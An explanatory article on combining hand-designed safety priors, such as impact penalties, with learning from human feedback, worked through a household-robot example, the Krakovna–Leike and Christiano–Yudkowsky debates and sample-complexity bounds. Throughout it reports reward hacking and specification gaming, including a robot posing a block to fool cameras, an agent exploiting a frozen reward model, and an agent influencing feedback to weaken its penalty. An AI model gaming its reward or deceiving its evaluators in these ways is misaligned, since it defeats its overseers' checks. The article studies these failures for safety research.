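# Combining hand-designed safety priors with learning from human feedback

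## What are hand-designed safety priors and learning from human feedback?

Hand-designed safety priors and learning from human feedback are two ways of getting an AI system to respect things that its stated goal leaves out. A hand-designed safety prior is a tendency to avoid a foreseen kind of harm, such as breaking things, that people build into the system before training starts. In learning from human feedback, people judge samples of the system's behaviour, and training moves the system towards the behaviour they favour. Some AI safety researchers have proposed combining the two, arguing that a system with the right built-in tendencies should need fewer human judgements. Both methods developed within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can.

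### The cup and the vase

Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a cup, and a vase stands in its path. The robot is the agent. A state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot and the cup are and whether the vase is intact. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions, and training adjusts the policy to make the total score as high as possible. In this example, the developers award 50 points when the robot hands over the cup and deduct 1 point for every step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the same scoring in its small test worlds. The direct route goes through the vase, takes ten steps and scores 40 points. The route around the vase takes twelve steps and scores 38, so a well-trained robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

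*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the value of a state as the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, often with later rewards counting for a little less. When the robot has the cup in its gripper and five steps to go, the reward for its next step is −1, as for most steps, but the value of its state is 45 because the delivery is close. If somebody then locks the door between the robot and its owner, the value drops sharply, but the reward for taking a step doesn't change.

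The developers wanted the vase to survive but left it out of the reward function. This mismatch between the stated objective and the real one is a specification problem. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want. This is fairly easy when the task is to spot traffic lights in a picture, but hard for many other tasks. Leike and colleagues define the problem more precisely using two scores: the reward function, which the agent sees, and the performance function, which is hidden from the agent and captures what the designers really want. There is a specification problem wherever the two differ.

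*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. The designer could deduct points for knocking over the vase, but would also need penalties for damaging other things in the room, from electrical sockets to the paint on the walls, and may not manage to list them all.

Simple tests support this. In one of the gridworlds, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, and the hidden score deducts 10 points for a corner and 5 for a wall. Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning programs on the gridworlds. Both learned to get fairly high visible scores, but neither did well on the hidden scores where the two differed. Nine years later, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the same worlds to four language models without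 telling them the goal. On the box task, the visible score exceeded the hidden one by between 6.4 and 9.5 points on average. Çağatan and Zhao do not draw strong conclusions from that gap. But if their version keeps the original deductions, a run can lose at most 10 points, so each model must have left the box stuck in well over half of its runs.

### Learning the reward from people

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the feedback method into three steps: collecting human judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and training the agent on the reward model. The method is useful because people often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to demonstrate it or write a rule for it.

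The robot makes some trips, badly at first. A person watches recordings of two of them, one in which the robot walks round the vase (trip A) and one in which it goes straight through (trip B), and picks A. After many such choices, a program fits a reward model, a reward function learned from human feedback instead of written by hand. The model is usually a neural network, fitted so that its scores agree with the choices as closely as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the robot to score highly on the reward model. People compare the improved robot's new trips, and the cycle repeats.

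Most later work follows the version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips of the agents' behavior, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. The experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of what the agents did.

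Fitting the reward model requires some link between scores and choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. Add up the reward that the model assigns over the whole of clip A and call the total R(A); do the same for B. Then

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in total reward. It equals one half when the totals are equal and rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. In chess, the gap in rating points between two players predicts who will win in much the same way.

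Suppose the reward model starts with the developers' original scores, 38 for trip A and 40 for trip B. The difference is −2, so the formula gives a probability of only 0.12 that the person prefers A. The person does prefer A, so the error, defined as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, is 2.1. The fitting procedure changes the scores to reduce this error. If the model learns to deduct 4 points for a broken vase, trip B's score drops to 36. The difference becomes +2, the predicted probability rises to 0.88, and the error falls to 0.13.

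The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 points to every trip's score would not change them, so a reward model's raw score means little on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the formula does not commit anyone to the view that human values are literally a single number. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for some human error by assuming that people answer at random one time in ten.

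Language models are trained with the same procedure, with a user's prompt as the state and a whole reply as the action. People compare two replies to the same prompt. Lambert describes this as one of several stages in training current models. He estimates that a human comparison costs around a dollar or more, while a judgement from another AI model costs less than a cent. Using fewer human comparisons can therefore save money.

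*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) sets out the most ambitious hope for the method, which is that a reward model taught people's intentions accurately enough will penalise broken vases and every other harm of this kind, so nobody will have to design a remedy for each. The paper explicitly assumes that people can teach a model this accurately, which requires them to supply the right data and the model to generalise from it correctly.

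### Building in a solution by hand

The other approach takes one known problem and solves it directly. For the vase, a problem-specific solution of this kind is an impact penalty, a term subtracted from the reward in proportion to how far the agent changes its surroundings. In its simplest form,

total = task reward − β × change made

where β is a weight that the designer picks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply the deduction at every step and measure the change as the deviation of the present state from some baseline state. The simplest baseline is the room as it was at the start. The formula has no entry for vases, which is its attraction: the same term covers the sockets and the paint.

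Suppose the change is measured once, at the end of the trip, as the number of objects the robot has moved or broken. Delivering the cup always adds one unit, since the cup has moved. The direct trip now scores 40 − 2β, the trip round the vase 38 − β, and staying on the charger 0. With β at 5, these scores are 30, 33 and 0, so the robot goes round. It still smashes the vase if β is below 2, and it never leaves the charger if β is above 38. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the same problem and considers one possible solution, which is to start with a very high weight and lower it until the agent does the job, hopefully without causing harm along the way.

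Penalizing damage instead of forbidding it lets an agent do tasks that require some damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which an agent can't make without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it, but a large reward for making it can outweigh a penalty for breaking the eggs. A very large task reward could outweigh the penalty for a great deal of damage, so *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) caps the task reward but not the penalty. The choice of baseline can cause a separate problem, because penalizing every change from a room's starting state gives a robot a reason to stop its owner from rearranging the furniture.

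### Inductive biases and priors

An impact penalty can also help a system that learns from people, because a comparison gives the system little information about what they want. The person who picked trip A may care about the vase, care about anything fragile, dislike loud noises, or like the robot to keep to the left. Each explanation fits the choice, but what the robot should do in the next room depends on which one is true.

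A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one explanation over others that fit the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, and argued that consistency alone is never enough to choose. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) takes up Mitchell's argument and adds that there is always at least one explanation that fits the past cases but gets every new one wrong. A learner therefore needs a bias, but a bad one can leave it worse off than not guessing at all. According to *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023), a good bias often reduces the number of examples a learner needs but makes the learner less flexible.

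A prior expresses the same idea as a probability assigned to each explanation before the learner sees any data. Evidence can usually change these probabilities. *How to Shift Bias* distinguishes an exclusive bias, which removes some explanations from consideration, from a preferential bias, which ranks them but lets enough evidence overturn the ranking.

A safety prior is an inductive bias that people deliberately build into a learner so that it starts out favouring safe behaviour. Amodei and colleagues sketch one in which an agent that is unsure of its reward function starts out believing that a random change to its surroundings is more likely to be very bad than very good, because people have already arranged those surroundings roughly to their liking. In the gridworlds paper, Leike and colleagues suggest building in a "reversibility heuristic or prior" to discourage actions that the agent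 cannot undo.

The impact penalty can do this job. Suppose the reward model starts from the penalised scores, 33 for the trip round the vase and 30 for the trip through it. Before anyone has answered a question, the formula then gives a 0.95 chance that the person prefers the trip round the vase, compared with 0.12 under the original scoring, so the developers may not need to collect that comparison. The penalty can also increase the number of comparisons needed. If the owner asks the robot to clear out the attic, change is the point of the task, so the prior starts out wrong and people have to make extra comparisons to correct it. If the developers have fixed the penalty so that feedback cannot alter it, extra comparisons can at best work around it.

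### Ends and means

The people who give feedback have terminal goals, which they want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which they want only because they lead to something else. Someone who takes an umbrella to work wants to stay dry, and loses nothing by leaving it at home on a clear day. If we treat the delivered cup as the owner's terminal goal, the robot's grip on the cup is instrumental. A reward function that matched the owner's wishes would give reward for the delivery, and the usefulness of the grip would be included in the value of the state, which was 45 points in the earlier example.

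Short clips can blur the difference between a result the owner wants and a step towards it. Suppose the owner compares two seconds of the robot closing its gripper on the cup with two seconds of the robot facing a wall. Neither clip contains a delivery. The owner will probably pick the gripper clip. Under the comparison formula, that choice can only come from reward inside the clips, because the formula has no term for what happens afterwards. One reward model that fits the choice therefore gives the robot reward for gripping cups.

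This raises two questions, which researchers were already debating in a 2018 discussion. The first is whether a learner that starts with a penalty for disturbing things needs fewer human comparisons to reach the behaviour people want than a learner that starts without one. The second is whether a system can learn to distinguish ends from means from human feedback at all, or whether it will end up valuing the grip on the cup for its own sake.

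## Who proposed combining the two, and where did they disagree?

Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, AI safety researchers at DeepMind, led a discussion of both approaches at the Effective Altruism Global conference in London in 2018. Krakovna (2018), in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, proposed using problem-specific solutions "as an inductive bias for human-in-the-loop approaches", which learn from people. Krakovna had worked on problem-specific solutions as lead author of the paper on stepwise relative reachability, and Leike had helped develop training from human comparisons, a human-in-the-loop approach.

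Krakovna's post makes the proposal in one sentence, with no experiment to support it. Much of the reasoning for and against it appears in an exchange from two years earlier between Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Pink cars and burritos

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, asked how to build a very capable AI that people could safely order to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI must not choose poisonous paint because it is cheaper, run over people who stand between it and a car, or paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car. He wanted researchers to work on such requirements separately, and one of his proposals was a measure of impact. Whether an impact is bad depends on everything that people value, but its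 size may be much simpler to define. An AI that avoided all big impacts would also avoid the big bad ones.

Christiano replied in the comments on Arbital, the website that carried the article. He wanted to turn nearly all of these problems into learning problems. For example, a person would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn to avoid them. He thought it was an empirical question which problems would be hard for a learner. He expected this approach to make vague philosophical problems precise, because each would become a problem of earning more reward in some training environment. Researchers could then focus on whatever learning could not handle and leave the rest until better algorithms existed. He also pointed to the poor record of hand-coding, and wrote that even reasoning with probabilities now looked like something a system should learn for itself.

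That record is better evidence about performance than about safety. When a learned program beats a hand-coded one at recognising faces, developers can see it in a test and switch. But a learned safety rule can pass every test and still fail in a situation that people didn't think to include.

In his reply of 16 March 2016, Yudkowsky similarly worried that no experiment would settle the disagreement before AI reached the stage where it mattered. If simple systems misbehaved, Christiano could answer that more capable ones would predict people's wishes better, and if the simple ones behaved perfectly, Yudkowsky could answer that the test problems were too much like the training problems. He also suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how far people need to understand, at least in the abstract, how a system has to work before they stake their lives on it.

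Yudkowsky had no objection to trying the two approaches in parallel. Christiano found it strange to start with Yudkowsky's approach, but said he might come round to something like it once researchers had set everything up as a learning problem and could see which parts were both difficult and important. He would therefore wait until learning ran into problems, but Yudkowsky doubted that the problems would show up in time.

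Their next argument, about burritos, comes closer to the 2018 proposal. Yudkowsky's article describes a conservative learner, which looks for a simple rule that fits its examples and covers as little else as possible. After seeing 20 burritos, it would make a 21st much like them. A less cautious learner might accept anything that looks like a burrito, including one full of botulinum toxin, unless the developers had shown it a poisoned burrito as a bad example. Conservatism is an inductive bias, and Yudkowsky wanted it partly so that people would not have to think of all the bad examples.

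Christiano (2016) answered that this depends on what determines whether something is a burrito. He felt hopeless about people supplying examples and hoping that the AI extends the concept as they intended. But if people instead have a procedure, however slow, that they could actually run to judge any burrito, then an agent that could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would earn high reward by making only those, and nobody would need to build in the caution.

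In the follow-up on Arbital, Yudkowsky asked whether it wasn't much simpler to generalise cautiously from sample burritos than to define a judge that could detect every poison. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI making the burritos. If it checks one burrito in a hundred, it can use 50 times as much computation per check as the AI used to make the burrito, and total computation rises by only half. The AI might still find a deception that the judge never considers, which Christiano called the biggest open problem for his approach.

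Christiano also passed on a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had shown a robot how to put a block in a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position that made it look to the cameras as if it were in the slot. He believed that the team solved this by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints. In this small example, people repaired a learned goal using something they knew about the problem. It was an easy case because anyone in the room could see where the block was.

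### What Krakovna and Leike agreed on

Krakovna and Leike listed arguments for relying on human feedback alone and arguments for adding problem-specific solutions, and each rated every argument from 1 to 10. A contributor to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #31* (2018) welcomed the exercise but noted that most of the views came without explanations. Other work by Krakovna and Leike explains some of their reasoning.

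They agreed that one of the two strongest reasons for pure learning was that a system might pick up some safety-relevant concepts without being specifically taught them. Leike and colleagues, in their paper on reward modeling, suggest that an agent that has learned to do a wide range of real tasks may have had to learn about cooperation, fairness and what other people are thinking. People could then explain what they want in terms of concepts the agent already has, which should take much less feedback than teaching the concepts from scratch. Christiano had made the related point in Arbital's *Act based agents* that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. This is convincing for gross harms, but less so for the household robot, which has to know whether its particular owner minds a scratch on the table.

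The other strong reason for using human feedback was that a person watching the robot can object to something nobody had thought of, whereas the designer of an impact penalty has to foresee that side effects will be a problem. But the person has to see the problem first, and Leike and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on an agent's behaviour comes only after the event, which is too late when an outcome is so harmful that the agent must learn to avoid it without ever causing it. They suggest that people could give feedback on hypothetical cases, perhaps described in words, but somebody then has to imagine the cases. A penalty for irreversible changes would apply from the robot's first trip.

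Krakovna and Leike both rated a useful inductive bias and greater understanding and trust as the best reasons for adding problem-specific solutions. On understanding and trust, Krakovna points out that it can be hard to tell whether a system has received the right amount and type of human data to behave safely. With a hand-designed penalty, developers at least know what they have put in. Leike's paper includes a version of the same argument, that researchers who manage to specify a safety property formally can make it an explicit part of the agent's design. One of the two examples it cites is Krakovna's work on side effects.

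They also agreed about reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing what people wanted. This can happen with any scoring rule that stays fixed while the agent searches for loopholes. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score plummeted. A hand-written penalty is usually fixed too, so it might have the same weakness, though Krakovna thought that making problem-specific methods adaptive would not be very hard. For example, people's feedback could change the weight of an impact penalty, but an agent that learned to influence the feedback could then weaken the penalty.

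### The case for leaving it to learning

Later in November 2018, Leike and colleagues published the fullest argument for the learning side. They hoped that a single learned reward function would be a "one-stop solution" for side effects, an agent's resistance to being switched off, and cheating when nobody is watching.

They give two reasons for their Assumption 1, that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. First, most people learn what others want, so the task can't be impossibly hard. Second, machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labelled examples. Some intentions may also have no precise definition, in which case learning would be the only option.

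They add a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. A history is the full record of what an agent has observed and done. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its users intend and avoids every problem on the list. Now define a reward function that checks the history every few steps:

reward = 1 if the history so far is in H, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets the highest total reward by staying in H the whole time. So if H is not empty, some reward function makes good behaviour optimal.

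The proof is correct, but it shows very little about learning. Writing down this reward function would require a complete list of acceptable histories, and developers who had such a list would not have a specification problem. The same proof would work for any set of histories, including the set of all histories in which the robot breaks the vase. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the reward model must be able to represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data given its inductive biases, and generalise correctly, and that the trained agent's behaviour must then come close enough to H.

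The paper comes closest to Krakovna's proposal in its discussion of the amount of data. It says that with unlimited data of the right kind, even a lookup table could store the correct reward function. But people's time is limited, so the reward model has to generalise from a small sample, and a system without human inductive biases may do so in surprising ways. The paper therefore concedes that more labelled data may not be enough and that developers may also have to supply the right inductive bias.

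This concedes less than it seems to, because the inductive biases that Leike and colleagues go on to discuss are general features of neural networks, such as their architecture and training procedure. They note, for instance, that many modern networks extrapolate in a straight line beyond their training data, so a reward model could assign an enormous reward to an extreme input. A different design might prevent that, but it would not give the robot any information about vases. They discuss the formally specified safety properties separately, as a way to increase trust. Leike and colleagues had both ingredients of Krakovna's proposal but did not suggest that the safety properties could reduce the need for feedback.

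They preferred to save human effort in other ways, such as using material that people have already made. They estimate that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million. They also consider side-constraints, which block an action outright. A side-constraint would stop a robot from breaking a vase even if the reward model wrongly awarded 10 points for something the robot can do only by breaking it, whereas a 4-point deduction would not. Their constraints are also learned, however, so people have to work out which actions could lead to disaster and teach the system to recognise them. The paper lists this extra work as the main drawback.

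For tasks that people can't judge unaided, the paper proposes recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones. Krakovna, under the username Vika, shared the paper on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda* (2018). Christiano commented there that the idea fitted his own framework, though he understood that the DeepMind group had reached it mostly independently. Both programmes work only if people, with help, can judge behaviour more easily than an AI can produce it. Another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that people's judgement is reliable only in familiar circumstances, which a powerful AI might quickly change. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the paper's scope.

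### The disagreement about objectives and strategies

Krakovna and Leike disagreed mainly about the fourth argument for adding problem-specific solutions, which concerned objectives and strategies, or terminal and instrumental goals. Krakovna reports that Leike expected these issues to be easier to solve than she did, but she doesn't explain why in her commentary.

The reward modeling paper suggests a likely reason for Leike's optimism. In its approach, the reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it, so users only have to evaluate outcomes. If the robot's owner judged only deliveries, the robot would learn for itself that gripping the cup helps, without a separate reward for the grip.

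Parts of the same paper support Krakovna's side. Leike and colleagues note that people who train agents by scoring them often teach a shaped reward function, which also rewards progress towards the goal, and that their scores depend on what the agent is currently doing. An owner who gives the robot a high score for gripping the cup for the first time is rewarding a strategy. Learning from demonstrations has a related difficulty, because the same behaviour fits many reward functions. One of them gives zero for everything, which makes every action equally good, so whatever the person did counts as optimal.

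In 2020 Krakovna, Uesato, Leike and six colleagues published the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*. The term refers to behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The article gives the example of a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies someone else's. The teacher presumably wants good homework because it usually comes from learning the material, but the student gets the reward without learning it.

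Asking people to judge only final outcomes would remove some of this confusion, but the feedback would be less detailed. The owner would give one judgement on the whole trip after the delivery, rather than comparing short clips from many moments of it, and the system would have to infer which of the robot's actions made the trip good or bad.

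## Why would a good prior reduce the human data needed?

Whether the owner judges a whole trip or compares two short clips, each answer gives the robot very little information. A comparison provides at most one bit, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) point out in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Such an answer rules out half of the possible explanations, so three answers can reduce eight equally likely explanations to one. In general, picking out an explanation with prior probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A good prior gives the true explanation a high probability from the start, so people have to supply fewer bits. They have to supply three if that probability is 1/8, but only one if it is 1/2.

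When the answer to a comparison is already 95% predictable, as it was for the robot's two trips once the impact penalty was in place, the answer provides only 0.29 bits of information on average.

### A house with 20 features

Suppose a house has 20 features that the robot might disturb, such as the vase, the rug and the paint on the walls. A plan is acceptable if it disturbs nothing the owner cares about. Each hypothesis is a possible list of the features the owner cares about, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such lists. If they are all equally likely, finding the right one takes 20 bits, which the robot could get by asking about each feature in turn. If the owner answers at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed of their contractors, each answer carries at most 0.71 bits and the robot needs at least about 28 answers.

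Feedback usually comes in a less tidy form, with the robot proposing whatever plan its work calls for and the owner approving or rejecting it. A standard bound covers this case. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit it to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues, and Schapire and Xi (2008) prove it in *COS 511*, lecture notes from Princeton.

Call a hypothesis bad if it misjudges more than a fraction ε of plans. Each randomly drawn plan has a chance of more than ε of exposing a bad hypothesis, so the hypothesis survives m independent plans with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Let |H| be the number of hypotheses. Even if all of them were bad, the chance that any survived would be at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the designers will accept, and solving for m gives

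m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound for the 20-feature house is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.05, or 338 examples after rounding up. This is far more than 20, partly because many randomly drawn plans give the robot no new information and partly because the bound covers the worst case. Schapire and Xi call the bound very loose, but think it captures how the data needed depends on the number of hypotheses.

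A prior that at most three features matter leaves only 1,351 lists, so the robot needs 10.4 bits and the bound falls to 205 examples. The prior eliminates more than 99.8% of the hypotheses but lowers the bound by only 39%. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and about 60 of the examples come from the ln(1/δ) term, which the prior doesn't affect.

The saving can be much larger when there are more features. Yao and colleagues study reward models that compute scores as weighted sums of features and use formulas such as Bradley–Terry to link scores to choices. With d features and n comparisons, the lowest error any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n. If only k features have nonzero weight, it is proportional to k log(d/k)/n. If ten of a thousand features matter, k log(d/k) is about 46, compared with 1,000 for d, although these figures omit constants that may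 differ between the two cases.

They also tested the idea on language models by adding a penalty that pushes most of the weights in a reward model's final layer towards zero. When they trained only that layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, the penalty improved its accuracy in predicting people's choices by at least 3%. When they trained the whole model, the gain was 0.9%. This supports the claim that a prior can help a model learn more from the same human data, but it isn't evidence about a safety prior, because the assumption that few features matter doesn't favour vases over anything else.

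### Asking first

A different prior for the house is "change nothing without permission". The robot initially assumes that the owner cares about all 20 features, and asks about a feature only when a plan would disturb it. If a plan would disturb the rug, a chair, a lamp and a door, the robot can find out whether to go ahead by asking four questions.

The robot with the prior needs only four bits because it learns nothing about the other 16 features. Comparing its four questions with the 205 examples is therefore a little unfair, since the examples are also meant to prepare the robot for future plans. If its plans eventually disturb everything in the house, it will have asked 20 questions, as many as a robot with no prior that asked about everything on the first day. But it asks each question only when a plan makes it relevant, so it may never need to ask some of them.

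The prior also changes which errors the robot can make before it has any data. It can disturb something the owner cares about, or hold back when the owner wouldn't have minded. A robot that assumes at most three features matter leaves at least 17 unprotected on its first day, whichever three it guesses. If it learns from its own trips, it may break several things while collecting its 205 examples. Even after that, the bound allows it to misjudge 5% of plans, and every one of those mistakes could break something.

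The robot that asks first starts by protecting every feature, and stops protecting one only when the owner says they don't mind it changing. If the owner answers correctly, the robot never knowingly disturbs a listed feature that matters, so its early errors waste time but don't break vases. People's answers make the robot more useful, but it doesn't need any data from them to rule out the harmful errors.

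This works only if someone has listed the right features and the robot can predict which ones a plan will disturb. A feature that nobody listed gets no protection. A real house also has thousands of features, and few owners would tolerate a question about each one. An impact penalty is a milder form of the same idea.

### Hard and soft priors

Suppose the owner cares about ten features, but the robot's prior rules out more than three. No amount of data can correct this, so the robot will protect at most three of the ten. Even if it protects three, it will be wrong about 35% of plans that disturb a single feature chosen at random, and each of those plans would disturb something the owner cares about.

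Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends soft, or preferential, biases instead. The earlier bound extends to this case. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces the extension to work by the computer scientist David McAllester in the late 1990s. It replaces |H| with 1/P, where P is the prior probability of the hypothesis that the learner chooses. If the learner always chooses the most probable hypothesis that fits its data, the prior probability of the truth determines how many examples are enough:

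m = (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

When all hypotheses are equally likely, 1/P equals |H|, so the formula is the same as before. The table applies the formula to the house, with one share of the probability divided equally among the lists of up to three features and the rest divided equally among the longer lists.

| Probability that at most three features matter, according to the prior | Examples needed if at most three matter | Examples needed if ten matter |
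|---|---|---|
| All lists equally likely | 338 | 338 |
| 90% | 207 | 384 |
| All but one in a million | 205 | 614 |
| 100% | 205 | No number is enough |

The 90% prior reduces the data needed almost as much as certainty would when it is right, but adds 46 examples when it is wrong. Even a prior with million-to-one odds against the truth less than doubles the data needed, because the number of examples also grows with the logarithm of those odds.

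Wilson gives evidence that soft biases work well in practice. He fitted curves to data sets of different sizes using a simple polynomial, a complicated one, and a complicated one with a heavier penalty on more complicated terms. The penalised version did as well as or better than the others at every size. He also cites work on predicting the properties of molecules, which don't change when a molecule is rotated. A network with a soft preference for this symmetry did about as well as one with the symmetry built in, and did much better on problems where the symmetry was only approximate. Yao and colleagues' language-model penalty is also soft. They weakened it as the data grew, and the share of weights in use rose from about 4.5% with 800 comparisons to 7.5% with 3,200.

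For a safety prior, the robot's behavior during the delay also matters. A robot with a soft preference for short lists may smash things before it discovers that the list is long, while one with a soft preference for asking first will mostly annoy people until it learns that it doesn't need to ask. The advantage of hard priors is that mistaken or manipulated feedback can't overturn them. They make most sense for rules that the designers are confident will never need an exception.

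### A limit on the number of corrections

A robot with a hard prior might at least notice that something is wrong. If it assumes that at most three features matter and the owner forbids disturbing four, no hypothesis fits all the answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a similar check in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, which also proves a limit on how many corrections people need to give.

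MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again. In this method, designers give the robot its task and a safety constraint, which is a weighted sum of features. They choose the features but leave most of the weights unset. A person watches the robot and corrects it with commands such as "up" or "left", and the robot uses the direction of each correction but not its size.

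The method assumes that corrections on average point towards a better plan, with more emphasis on safety as the robot gets closer to danger. It also assumes that people step in before the robot leaves the safe region. After each correction, the robot discards every set of weights that conflicts with these assumptions. It then tries the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region of weights. Each cut passes through the weights the robot is using, so choosing central ones ensures that each correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, where r is the number of weights.

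Let V be the volume of the starting region and v the volume of a ball of weights that would all satisfy the person. The robot must find acceptable weights before the remaining volume falls below v, which gives a limit of

K = ln(V/v) / ln(r/(r − 1))

corrections, rounded up. With two weights, every correction removes at least half the region, so it is worth at least one bit. With 20 weights, the guarantee is only 5% per correction, and it can take 14 corrections to halve the region. Doubling the number of weights more than quadruples the limit if the range and precision of each weight stay the same, so a prior that rules out irrelevant features would help here too.

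Xie and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people. For a pendulum with two unknown weights, it needed about 12 corrections on average, compared with about 240 for a method that treated the size of each correction as meaningful. For a simulated robot arm with five weights, it needed 25 to 30 corrections, below the formula's limit of 69.

They then recruited 15 people to correct a simulated drone flying through a gate and a simulated robot arm reaching through a slot. In both simulations, 89% of trials succeeded, and the successful ones took about 16 corrections on average. The participants also taught a real arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past, and 84% of those trials succeeded, with about seven corrections on average. These are few corrections for real human feedback, but the designers had already provided the features, the form of the constraint and a model of how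 the robot moves.

If the starting region doesn't contain the right weights, the remaining region shrinks to nothing at the edge of the starting region. The robot can therefore watch for weights very close to that edge and report a failure. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving the pendulum a starting region that was too small, and the program stopped after the seventh correction. They didn't test what happens when the designers leave out a relevant feature, which is the more worrying case for a household robot.

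The main cause of failure in the user studies was human error. A wrong correction can rule out the correct weights, and the proof doesn't cover this case. A successful trial can also leave the drone with an incomplete rule. All its targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and it learned the top edge but not the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect it would fail with a target below the gate.

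### Wrong assumptions about people

A learner also has to assume something about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied what happens when this assumption is slightly wrong in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a reward function by watching someone act.

To learn a reward function from a person's behavior, the system needs a model of how someone with a given reward function would act. The usual models assume that people act optimally, or that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. The models also include a discount rate, which determines how much less later rewards count, and a description of what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the usual models can't guarantee a roughly correct reward function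 if the discount rate is even slightly wrong. They measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. With a wrong discount rate, the models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is very large on this scale. The same is true of a tiny mistake about what actions lead to. A mistake about how randomly the person acts is harmless by comparison, since the learned reward function still ranks policies correctly.

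To see how a tiny mistake can matter so much, assign any number Φ to each state and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount rate. Over a long enough trip the additions cancel out, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. They don't change the person's best course of action, so the learner can't detect them. But suppose the learner used a rate of 0.99 and the person's real rate is 0.98. The additions no longer cancel, and an extra 0.01 × Φ remains at each step. If Φ is 5,000 for standing in the hallway, that is 50 points per step, as much as the robot earns for delivering a cup.

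This is a worst case. Skalse and Abate show that such reward functions exist, not that a learner would usually choose one. A prior against enormous hidden numbers would make this example very unlikely. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions may help, but warn that this isn't straightforward because the restricted set has to contain the true reward function. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives an extreme example in which the learner knows that only one event is ever rewarded, so an error in the discount rate no longer affects which policy is best. But in his summary of that paper, Skalse writes that prior knowledge mostly doesn't change the results much.

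Skalse and Abate also suggest training agents in ways that allow for errors in the learned reward, and they cite Krakovna's work on side effects as one example. An impact penalty could limit the damage when the learned reward is wrong, which is a reason to add one even if it saves no human data.

### What the bounds leave out for large neural networks

The house has about a million hypotheses, while a reward model with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion. For that model, the first bound would require about 220 billion examples at ε = 0.05, but one of the data sets that Yao and colleagues used has 76,300. According to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), standard bounds of this kind often give upper limits above 100% for the error rates of deep networks, which are true but useless.

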